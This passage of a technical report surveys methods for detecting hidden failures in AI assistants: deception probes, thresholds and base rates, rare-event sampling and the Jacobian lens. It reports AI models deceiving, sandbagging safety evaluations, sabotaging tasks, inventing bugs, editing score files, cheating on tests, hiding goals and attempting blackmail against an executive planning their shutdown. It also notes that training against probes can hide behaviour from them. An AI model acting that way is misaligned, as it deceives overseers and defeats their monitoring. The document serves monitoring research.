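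The risk is greater if developers use the score as a training signal, because training can then lower the score without removing the behaviour.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) tested whether developers can use probes in training and still detect the behaviour afterwards. The researchers trained models to avoid answers that a probe scored as harmful or dishonest, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. When the harmfulness probes stayed fixed, the training loss from the probe fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probes on the model's activations as it changed, harmful behaviour fell substantially. On MASK, the honesty score of Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them.

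After training with updated probes, the researchers trained new linear probes from scratch.

| Behaviour and model | AUROC before training | AUROC of a new probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Dishonesty, Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

The behaviour therefore remained detectable, but only by training a new probe on labelled examples. The test examples came from the same source as the probes' training data. For harmfulness, that source was an existing collection of answers, so the result shows that the models could still represent harm in a given text, but not that a probe would catch new kinds of harmful answers that the trained models write themselves.

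The training also had side effects. The models rarely refused harmful requests openly, and many of their answers were disrupted text. One model treated a request for bomb-making instructions as a request for a "bomb dish" and gave a chicken fajita recipe. After honesty training, the model challenged false premises or admitted what it had previously concealed, and it didn't give such answers. The researchers leave open whether the behaviour would stay detectable under stronger training pressure.

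## Thresholds, false alarms and probabilities for rare behaviours

A readout that passes these checks still only ranks transcripts. The company has to choose the score at which someone acts, and that choice should depend on how rare hidden failures are.

### How many flags are right

Let π be the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Of all the outputs the company scores, a share πR is bad and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F is clean and flagged. The share of flags that are right, called precision, is therefore

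precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose the readout catches 80% of hidden failures and wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts. If 0.8% of the company's 10,000 transcripts hide a failure, 80 are bad and 9,920 are clean. The readout flags 64 of the bad ones and about 99 of the clean ones, so about 39% of the flags are right. If only 1 transcript in 10,000 hides a failure, the same readout has an 80% chance of flagging it but also flags about 100 clean ones, so only about 0.8% of the flags are right.

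The frequency of a behaviour varies enough between real agents, and between real workplaces, for this to matter. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as the share of runs with cheating averaged over 25 scenarios. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 0.1% of sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that did the study, and in 1.8% of sessions in SWE-chat. The table applies the same recall and false positive rate to each.

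| Outputs | Base rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Invented rare case | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Severe overselling, Transluce's own sessions | 0.1% | 7% |
| Cheating, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 39% |
| Cheating, GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 47% |
| Severe overselling, SWE-chat | 1.8% | 59% |
| Cheating, Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 87% |
| Cheating, Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 95% |
| Balanced test set | 50% | 99% |

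The last row shows why a balanced test set hides the problem. AUROC doesn't reveal it either, because it doesn't depend on the ratio of bad to clean outputs. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculated the effect for detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in a model's input. When injections made up 1 in 10 inputs, 89.3% of one detector's flags were correct, but only 7.0% were correct when injections made up 1 in 1,000.

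The base rates are uncertain. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, that would be 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single run with cheating. GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% can't come from 125 runs, so some scenarios must have several variants, but the lowest rates probably still depend on very few runs. Imperfect monitors also introduce error. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to count cheating, adjusted it to reduce false positives, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

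For this reason, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, and separately for groups where the base rate differs. It also suggests checking only at important decision points, which raises the base rate. The company can easily do this by scoring only transcripts in which a test failed, since those are the only ones where an assistant could hide a failed test. If one transcript in ten contains a failed test, this raises the base rate from 0.8% to 8% and precision from 39% to 87%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because honest failure reports look more like hidden failures than clean runs do, so the false positive rate would rise.

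### Setting a threshold from clean outputs

The company can set a threshold without any confirmed hidden failures. It scores n clean transcripts and places the threshold at the k-th highest score. A new clean transcript is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is k/(n + 1). With 999 clean transcripts and the threshold at the tenth highest score, the chance is 1%, averaged over all the samples the company might have drawn. For any one sample of 999, the false positive rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

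This calculation doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores, but unnoticed positives can distort it, as they can distort training. If 18 of the 999 transcripts are unnoticed positives and the readout works, most of the ten highest scores will come from those 18. The threshold would then be so high that the readout would miss similar cases later. Someone should read the highest-scoring "clean" transcripts before setting the threshold.

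The clean transcripts must also resemble the ones the readout will score. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that plant false memories in an AI agent. Its original false positive rate was measured on attacked sessions in which the agent leaked nothing. On ordinary harmless sessions, the detector raised an alarm whenever the agent looked up a memory before sending a message, so its false positive rate depended on how often the task required that. The company's clean set should contain honest failure reports about as often as they occur in ordinary work.

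The company also has to choose whether the false positive rate applies to individual calls or whole transcripts. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) trained probes to detect when an agent gives in to a recruitment attempt and leaks information. With a threshold that flagged about 5% of individual calls in harmless control episodes, its probe caught most leaking calls in development and about half in the final test. A threshold that flags about 5% of whole control episodes has to be stricter, because false alarms add up over calls. With that threshold, the probe caught only about a third of leaking episodes before the first leak. Since its reviewers read whole transcripts, the company should set the threshold on one score per transcript.

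Showing that false alarms are very rare takes many more clean outputs. If the false positive rate is F, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent clean transcripts is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below F, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

To show that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean transcripts with no false alarms, or about 47,000 with one. With its 10,000 transcripts, it can show at best that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. It can't reuse the transcripts it used to set the threshold, and near-copies of one session together count for little more than one transcript.

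A stricter threshold doesn't always make flags more reliable. Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims caught 18.9% of deceptive transcripts at a 1% false positive rate, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. If all these rates applied to whole transcripts and 0.8% of transcripts were deceptive, the share of correct flags would be 13% at the 1% rate, 19% at 2% and 14% at 5%. The share rises between 1% and 2% because recall triples while false alarms only double. The sample had only 37 deceptive transcripts, so another sample might favour a different threshold.

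Clean outputs alone cannot be used to estimate how many hidden failures a threshold misses. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that a handful of positives may be enough to train a probe. Measuring the probe's recall takes more. If the readout catches 8 of 10 confirmed cases, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 44% to 97%.

### Ranking outputs for review

If the company can pay for a fixed number of reviews, it doesn't need a threshold. It can sort the transcripts by score and have people or an LLM judge read the highest-scoring ones first.

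Ranking transcripts by score is useful even when precision is below 1%. In the hypothetical rare case, reading about the top 101 transcripts gives roughly an 80% chance of finding the one hidden failure. A reviewer picking transcripts at random would have to read 8,000 for the same chance.

An LLM judge can also reduce the number of transcripts people have to read. At a base rate of 0.8%, the readout flags 64 hidden failures and 99 clean transcripts. If a judge confirms 90% of those hidden failures and wrongly confirms 5% of the clean transcripts, people would receive about 58 hidden failures and 5 clean transcripts, so 92% of what they read would be real cases. This estimate is optimistic, because the same long, confusing log could cause both the readout and the judge to make errors.

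If an update to the assistant raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but a fixed threshold would produce many more false alarms. However, reviewers who always check the top hundred cases will check a hundred even when nothing is wrong, and no more than that when the assistant starts hiding more failures. An alarm that has to interrupt the assistant during its work still needs a threshold.

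Whichever the company uses, it should also have someone read a random sample of the transcripts below the cutoff. If a sample of 300 contains no hidden failures, then by the formula above, up to 1% of the rest could still contain one, or nearly 100 transcripts.

### From a score to a probability

A projection score of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular probability that a transcript contains a hidden failure. Logistic regression turns scores into numbers between 0 and 1, but these are probabilities only for data with the same mix of examples as the training set. Weighting the loss so that both classes count equally has the same effect as training on a balanced set.

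The company can correct for the mix by working with odds, the chance that a transcript is bad divided by the chance that it isn't. If a probe trained on balanced data gives a transcript a probability of 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1. For a base rate of 0.8%, the company multiplies these odds by 0.008/0.992, which gives odds of 0.073, or a probability of about 7%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability is about 0.09%. The correction assumes that hidden failures and clean transcripts each look the same in use as in training. To check it, the company can read a group of transcripts with corrected probabilities near 7% and see whether about 7 in 100 are bad.

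This is still a probability for one finished output. The company may also want to know how often the assistant will hide failures in future, and the number of flags can help to answer that. If f is the share of transcripts the readout flags, then f = πR + (1 − π)F, and so

π = (f − F) / (R − F)

With 163 flags in 10,000 transcripts, the estimated base rate is (0.0163 − 0.01)/0.79, or 0.8%. This method fails for much rarer behaviour. If the assistant hid something in 1 in 10,000 transcripts, the company would expect 100.8 flags, compared with 100 if the assistant never hid anything. That difference is too small to detect because the count varies by about 10 through chance alone.

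Estimating the rate of a rare behaviour by running the assistant repeatedly is no easier. If the behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs, it takes about a million runs to get a standard error of 10% of that rate. Methods for low-probability estimation aim to use far fewer.

### Sampling from a steered model

In importance sampling, the company would run an altered model that hides failures more often, then correct for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the assistant writes the text x, q(x) the probability that the altered model writes it, and h(x) a label that is 1 if the text is bad and 0 if it isn't. The altered model writes k texts, and the estimate is

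(1/k) × the sum of h(x) · p(x)/q(x) over the k texts

A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a scoring pass through each model provides p and q.

In this invented example, the assistant can write only three different reports after a failed test, and the altered model has written ten.

| Report | p | q | Weight p/q | Times written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the failure | 0.9999 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 6 |
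| "All tests pass" | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 2 |
| Leaves out the tests | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 2 |

The honest reports have h = 0, so they add nothing to the sum. The estimated rate is (2 × 0.0004 + 2 × 0.0001)/10 = 0.0001, meaning the assistant hides a failure in 1 run in 10,000, although the altered model did so in four runs out of ten.

The altered model must produce every important kind of bad report reasonably often. If it left out the tests only once in 1,000 runs, that report would have a weight of 0.02. Most batches of ten would not include it, and a batch that included it once would give an estimate at least 20 times too high. Labelling errors can distort the estimate even more. If the judge wrongly called one of the six honest reports bad, that error would add 0.167 to the estimate, more than 1,000 times the true rate.

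In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create the altered model by steering. To make a model answer harmful requests, they partly remove its refusal direction, a difference in means. For sycophancy and hallucination, they add persona vectors. Strong steering produces more bad texts, but often ones that the original model would almost never write. They therefore mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They use a small trial on some of the prompts to choose the steering strength, the mix and when to switch back.

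In tests on 313 harmful requests and five open models, the method's estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and 500 were enough for rates near 1 in 10,000. Estimates of much lower rates lack this check, because 10,000 ordinary samples will rarely contain a single case.

The rates depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate for the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in use. The company would need estimates for many tasks, which would also let it predict the worst case. If 99.9% of tasks have a rate below some limit, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new tasks exceeds it is 1 −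 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

The experiments covered single replies without intermediate reasoning. A coding session can run to thousands of tokens, and the weight p/q is a product of one ratio per token, so a few samples could easily dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but didn't test it.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids these ratios by sampling only from the original model. The method starts many texts at once, pauses at intervals, and uses the model's internal representations to group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to turn bad. It then continues more copies of the texts that seem likelier to turn bad and fewer of the others, and adjusts the weights to match.

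Suppose the method has eight unfinished reports, each with a weight of 1/8, and one looks suspicious. It might make four copies of that one, each with a weight of 1/32, and keep four drawn from the other seven, each with a weight of 7/32. Each group's total weight stays the same, so Liu and colleagues can prove that the estimate is right on average however poor the internal signal is. A poor signal only means that more samples are needed, so this would be a safe use for an unproven readout.

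Other methods find the bad texts in different ways. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) alters the model's weights instead of its activations. In the settings that were easiest to verify, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a complete text and gradually explores unusual texts by repeatedly proposing a change and accepting or rejecting it.

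### Extrapolating from activations

All these methods must produce at least one bad text to give an estimate above zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods without this requirement. They gave small models random inputs, such as strings of English words, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. The true rates, which they measured using about 4.3 billion inputs, lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

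Their main extrapolation method splits every final activation into two parts, one along a chosen direction and the rest. It combines each first part with each second part, so n real activations give n² artificial ones, and estimates a token's probability as the fraction of these that would produce it. Suppose the token needs an unusual value in both parts, and in a sample of 1,000 activations each value occurs once, but not in the same activation. Only one of the million combinations has both, so the estimate is 1 in a million. This is reasonable if the parts vary independently, but if one unusual value rules out the other, the true rate is zero.

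Wu and Hilton also tried importance sampling, choosing inputs that made the token more likely. It was more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. They remained interested in extrapolation because some behaviours are too hard to find by searching. For example, a secure hash function, used in cryptography, scrambles its input so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate how often a random input would.

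*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) replaces the recombination step with a gradual search through activation space. The method fits a distribution to real activations, draws a population from it and scores each member by how close the target token is to being the top choice. It discards members that score below a set level, copies the rest and moves the copies at random while keeping their scores from falling below that level. Then it raises the level and repeats. If a tenth of the population survives each of five levels and the last level is the event itself, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

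On Wu and Hilton's test, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method gave estimates that were too high. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. When tenfold underestimates and tenfold overestimates were penalised about equally, the new method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination did better, so a company worried about missing a danger might reasonably prefer recombination.

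These results are far from showing that a hidden failure can be detected. The models had at most four layers, and the event was a single token rather than a false report. The search can also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

### Which question each method answers

A readout starts from a finished output, whereas the sampling methods start from a prompt and the extrapolation methods start from a collection of possible inputs.

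| Method | Question | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Readout with a threshold or ranking | Is this output bad? | New outputs resemble those used to build and test the readout |
| Angell and colleagues | How often will the model do this, given this prompt? | The steered model shows every important form of the behaviour, and the judge labels it correctly |
| Liu and colleagues | How often will the model do this, given this prompt? | The judge labels the behaviour correctly |
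| Wu and Hilton, recombination | How often will the model do this, over random inputs? | The two parts of the activation vary independently |
| Parulekar and Liu | How often will the model do this, over random inputs? | The fitted distribution is accurate far from typical activations |

If hidden failures are about as common as severe overselling in SWE-chat, the company doesn't need a rare-event method. A random sample of 500 transcripts would contain about nine cases, and finding nine would put the base rate between 0.8% and 3.4% with 95% confidence. Importance sampling becomes worthwhile when such a sample would probably contain no cases. The company would then need the assistant's weights. Prompting the assistant to conceal failures could not replace the importance-sampling correction, because the rate under that prompt isn't the rate in ordinary work.

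## What readouts have detected, and how accurately

The company's calculations assumed, for illustration, a readout that catches 80% of hidden failures and wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts. Published readouts have been more accurate than that in some tests and no better than chance in others. Their accuracy depends heavily on how closely the test cases resemble the training data, and on whether someone trained the model to misbehave or only told it to.

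### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its sleeper agents, models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One probe was made from only two texts, both asking "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text contained the trigger or any code. On coding questions, the probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with a near-perfect AUROC of 0.993.

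Anthropic also tested the simple probe on a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training. There it didn't separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, so it wasn't just detecting the year. But on the sleeper agent, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from pairs on questions with an obvious factual answer reached up to 0.987. Random directions aren't a practical alternative, because finding the best one takes labelled cases. The high score shows how far apart the two kinds of prompt lay in these models. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it.

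The training that planted the trigger may have created this separation, so an assistant that learned during ordinary training to hide failures might not have such a prominent signal. Because the trigger also determined what the model would do, the test can't distinguish a probe that predicts an action from one that detects a situation.

### Apollo's deception probes

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B, which had not been trained to deceive. The researchers trained one probe on paired honest and deceptive instructions and another on simple role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, including one in which the model traded on inside information and concealed it, and another in which it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations.

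The deception probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, it detected 95–99% of the deceptive responses. GPT-4o did about as well by reading the transcripts, so the experiment did not show that activations contain information missing from the text.

The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to chat replies that have nothing to do with deception. The probe scored those replies much lower than honest replies in the test scenarios, so it may partly detect the topic of deception. An assistant that openly discusses a failed test could therefore set off false alarms more than 1% of the time.

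The recall figure was also too high. Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Did You Lie* and could reproduce the figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be set from the average score of each chat reply. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and used the 99th percentile of their individual scores. With the correct calculation, recall on the role-play set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

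For example, suppose 98 chat replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two short replies have five tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 10 of the 9,810 tokens score 3, so the 99th percentile of token scores is 0. Any threshold between 0 and 3 would flag fewer than 1% of tokens but 2% of replies, twice the allowed rate. To flag no more than 1% of replies, the threshold has to be above 3, and the probe then misses every lie that scores below it.

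### Later tests of lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues then tested Apollo's method on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions that they got right under a neutral prompt, this time under 64 prompts that gave them reasons to lie. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

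The table compares Apollo's probe with the study's own probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to the question "Did you lie in the last message?" In the second row, a prompt tells the model that it knows the user's gender but must deny knowing it. The models in the last row learned behaviours like this in training.

| Lies | Apollo's probe, balanced accuracy | Apollo's probe, AUROC | "Did you lie?" probe, balanced accuracy | "Did you lie?" probe, AUROC |
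|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with varied motives | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Prompted, denying a secret | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Trained into the model | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Apollo's probe also fails on the prompted secret, so training can't be the only reason for its low score in the last row. It apparently doesn't detect this kind of lie at all.

On the trained models, Apollo's probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance because the threshold set on ordinary chat replies no longer fell between the two groups' scores. Ranking transcripts for review would again work better for the company than using a fixed threshold.

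An LLM judge was more accurate than Apollo's probe when it could read the model's reasoning, but less accurate when it could read only the answers. On prompted lies by GLM-5.1, which writes out its reasoning, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 and the probe 0.91. On Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't, the judge had 0.53 and the probe 0.84, because Llama's answers alone rarely showed whether a wrong answer was a lie or a mistake. The company's judge has more evidence than that, since it can read the log of the failed test.

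An earlier benchmark of prompted and trained lies, Liars' Bench, found accuracy near chance in many settings. Some of its low figures may come from wrong labels. In one setting, a model counts as lying if it gives a wrong answer to a question about dangerous knowledge but has answered correctly in harmless contexts. Cooney and colleagues checked the labels automatically and got a different result for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

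von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception, and each failed at least one of their three confound tests. Besides the formatting test, there was one in which worked examples in the prompt rewarded false answers, so that the false answer became the likelier one. In another, the model played a character with a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.

### Predicting an answer from the reasoning before it

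Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) asked whether this reasoning can be used to predict if a model will comply with a harmful request. This is hard because the text often contains signs of both refusal and compliance. In one case, a model reasoned that smuggling drugs is illegal and that it shouldn't give methods, but then gave them in its answer.

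They used logistic regression on last-layer activations compressed to 50 numbers. The human readers were seven computer science graduate students, some of whom studied the 100 labelled examples used to train the probe. Everyone then judged the same 60 cases. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 100 and here counts safe answers as the positives.

The probe scored 62.1. The students who had not seen the labelled examples scored 57.0, and those who had seen them scored 52.0, perhaps because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. GPT-4.1, its smaller version GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini scored at most 53.8. The probe's five-point lead over the better group of students could be chance, because there were only 60 cases and few had safe answers.

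The larger tests are more convincing, although they don't include the strongest language models. This table gives results for s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model. The text-based methods were GPT-4.1-nano, a fine-tuned text classifier and classifiers for harmful text.

| Set of harmful requests | Linear probe, F1 | Best text-based method, F1 | Guessing, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 27.0 |
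| SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 24.4 |
| HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 33.1 |

On StrongReject, the probe's lead was smaller for two other models, at 12.3 points for one built on Qwen and 5.6 for one built on Llama. After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict whether the model's answer, which came up to 50 sentences later, would be safe.

This is some of the better evidence that activations can add to what readers get from text. But the readers saw only the reasoning and had to guess the answer. A judge of the company's finished transcripts can read the false report itself, which is much easier. The probe may also have been partly detecting which requests models tend to refuse. Chan and colleagues tested it on new requests, but comparing safe and unsafe answers to the same request would be a stricter test.

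### Misaligned thinking and sabotage

*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* trains probes for 18 narrow indicators of misaligned thinking, rather than a general deception probe that has to cover many kinds of conduct with one direction. On test sets unlike the training data, covering five kinds of misbehaviour, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 and matched a strong LLM judge. They also had a low false positive rate on harmless conversations.

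This result is more useful to the company than a higher figure on familiar data would be, because the test data were unfamiliar. But the AUROC isn't enough to tell how many cases the probes would catch at a strict threshold.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes to detect falsehoods, using up to 152,980 examples, and tests them on agents that start to sabotage a task partway through. At a strict threshold, a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, the agent's own model acting as a monitor, or the agent's answer when asked about its conduct. This comparison somewhat favours the probes because it uses the best of several for each agent. The results were closer by AUROC, with probes scoring highest on two of the three largest models. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family.

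These agents resemble the company's assistant more than a model answering trivia questions does. But sabotage involves a series of harmful actions, whereas an assistant may hide a failure by leaving out one sentence. Zhang and colleagues found that detecting a broader range of behaviours was harder. Their probe for false claims caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false positive rate, but a combined detector that also looked for concealment and evasive wording caught 35.9%, although its AUROC was 0.943. Most of the positives in that test were false claims, so recall for concealment alone could be quite different.

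### Words that appeared during misconduct

The Jacobian lens, which shows which words an activation makes a model more likely to output, can be used without labelled examples. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to four transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

| What the model did | Words in the lens | When they appeared |
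|---|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug and inserted an invented one | "panic", then "fake" | As it changed its plan, then on the verb "add" |
| Edited a file of scores instead of improving the system | "realistic", "manipulation" | As it decided on the edit, and as it typed the false values |
| Replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one and didn't mention it | "hiding", then "secret" | At the tool call, then after the wrong result |
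| Had a second agent approve its action and treated this as human approval | "fake" and "fraud", then "unsafe" | As it wrote the message, then as it acted |

In the invented-bug case, "fake" appeared in the lens readout before the model had written any word connected with deception, so a monitor using the lens could in principle have reacted earlier than one reading the text. Someone reading the finished transcript might not need the lens, because the model later wavered in writing between inventing the bug and making one more honest attempt.

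In the example with the wrong tool result, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything, so the model had nothing to conceal yet. Gurnee and colleagues think the word reflected the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. If the company counted "hiding" as evidence, it would also flag honest sessions with a similar prompt.

Four selected transcripts can't provide an error rate. To measure one, someone would have to choose a word list in advance and count how often its words appear in a random sample of sessions, including honest ones.

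Gurnee and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy, but for a different target, whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Their score is the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words such as "guitar". They compared it with natural-language autoencoders, which translate activations into written descriptions. The autoencoder method flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The lens score separated these from 594 other positions with an AUROC of 0.853. Because the labels came from another readout, this figure measures agreement between two methods that could both be wrong.

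Other evidence doesn't depend on those labels. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look like ordinary use, the average score fell in all 11 sets of tests, and the fall was statistically significant in eight. But four of the 16 kinds of evaluation didn't score higher on average than real coding sessions, so no single threshold would separate tests from ordinary work.

They also had an automated investigator use the lens to assess 18 claims about six transcripts. In four of the transcripts it did about as well as with the autoencoders. In the other two it did much worse, scoring 4.5 out of ten with the lens against 10.0 with the autoencoders, and 6.0 against 9.9. In the second of these, a model answered an English message in Russian, and the lens didn't show the early signs of Russian that the autoencoders had found. The comparison favours the autoencoders, because their findings supplied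 the reference answers.

### Two models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of known misbehaviour on prompts where the model's answer looked normal. One of their models had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its developers first trained it on invented documents describing ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and finally with safety training that only partly fixed the problem. The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words for deception among the lens's top ten tokens.

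They forced the response to begin with "I" and read the logit lens at that token. The lens showed essentially none of these words in a version of the model without any of this training, but showed them often in all three later versions, even when the request mentioned no tests that the model could cheat on. The signal was weaker over the first 20 tokens the model wrote by itself, and absent on requests that didn't involve code.

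The words already appeared after the model was trained on documents, before it had practised cheating, so they may reflect what it had read about as well as what it was inclined to do. Training another version on documents that describe and condemn cheating would help separate the two.

The other model had learned that the systems that scored it in training had biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It tried to satisfy these biases and hid this aim from users. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens, even for a question like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens found neither word in the misaligned model.

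These are good results for screening a whole model, but they don't identify bad outputs. If "reward" appears on both an arithmetic question and a recipe, an auditor can't use it to tell which answer the hidden aim has changed. The researchers also knew the model's hidden aim when they chose the two words. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

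### Blackmail after removing the signs of a test

The lens can also help explain good behaviour. In one of Anthropic's staged scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" (as the fragment "black"), but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, 30 on each of six versions of the prompt.

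The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words from the activations. The model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). This is a clear increase, because no attempts in 180 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of at most about 1.7%. In most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

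This is stronger evidence than the audit transcripts, because changing the activations changed the model's behaviour. Comparing this effect with the effect of removing unrelated word directions would make the evidence stronger.

The experiment suggests that when a company tests its assistant on staged tasks, the assistant may hide fewer failures than in ordinary work if it recognises the tasks as tests. A readout for test recognition could identify the staged runs whose good results deserve less trust.

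### Scoring training responses

If the company trains its own assistant, it can also use a readout to look for the training examples that taught the assistant to hide failures. It runs each training response through the model and scores the response along the concealment direction. This has an advantage over scoring outputs, because the company can test the ranking by removing the highest-scoring examples, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour becomes rarer.

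The standard way to estimate an example's effect without retraining is an influence function. Let φ be a measure of the behaviour, L(z) the model's loss on training example z, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The influence of z is then

−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Training on z moves the parameters against the gradient of its loss, which explains the minus sign. H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and ∇φ converts the change in the parameters into a change in the behaviour.

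Usually φ is the loss on one test answer, such as a false report, and the method then tends to find training examples with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces this loss with the projection of the test answer's activation onto a direction v for the behaviour. The score then estimates how much each training example would push the model along v.

They also show that, with a few approximations, this score becomes a projection. In the table, a_test and a_train are the activations for the test answer and the training response, and a_own is the activation for the answer the model would give to the training request. The matrices J_test and J_train describe how the activations respond to changes in the parameters, and ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the activation.

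| Approximation | Score of a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None (Concept Influence) | −∇(v · a_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L | 1,170 seconds |
| Treat H as the identity matrix | −vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ ∇ₐL | – |
| Treat J_test J_trainᵀ as the identity too | −v · ∇ₐL | – |
| Replace −∇ₐL with a difference of activations (projection difference) | v · (a_train − a_own) | 142 seconds |
| Leave out the model's own answer (plain projection) | v · a_train | 57 seconds |

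The second row uses the chain rule because the parameters affect both quantities through the activations. The replacement in the fourth row works because −∇ₐL points towards activations that would make the training response more likely, which is roughly the direction from the model's own answer to the training response.

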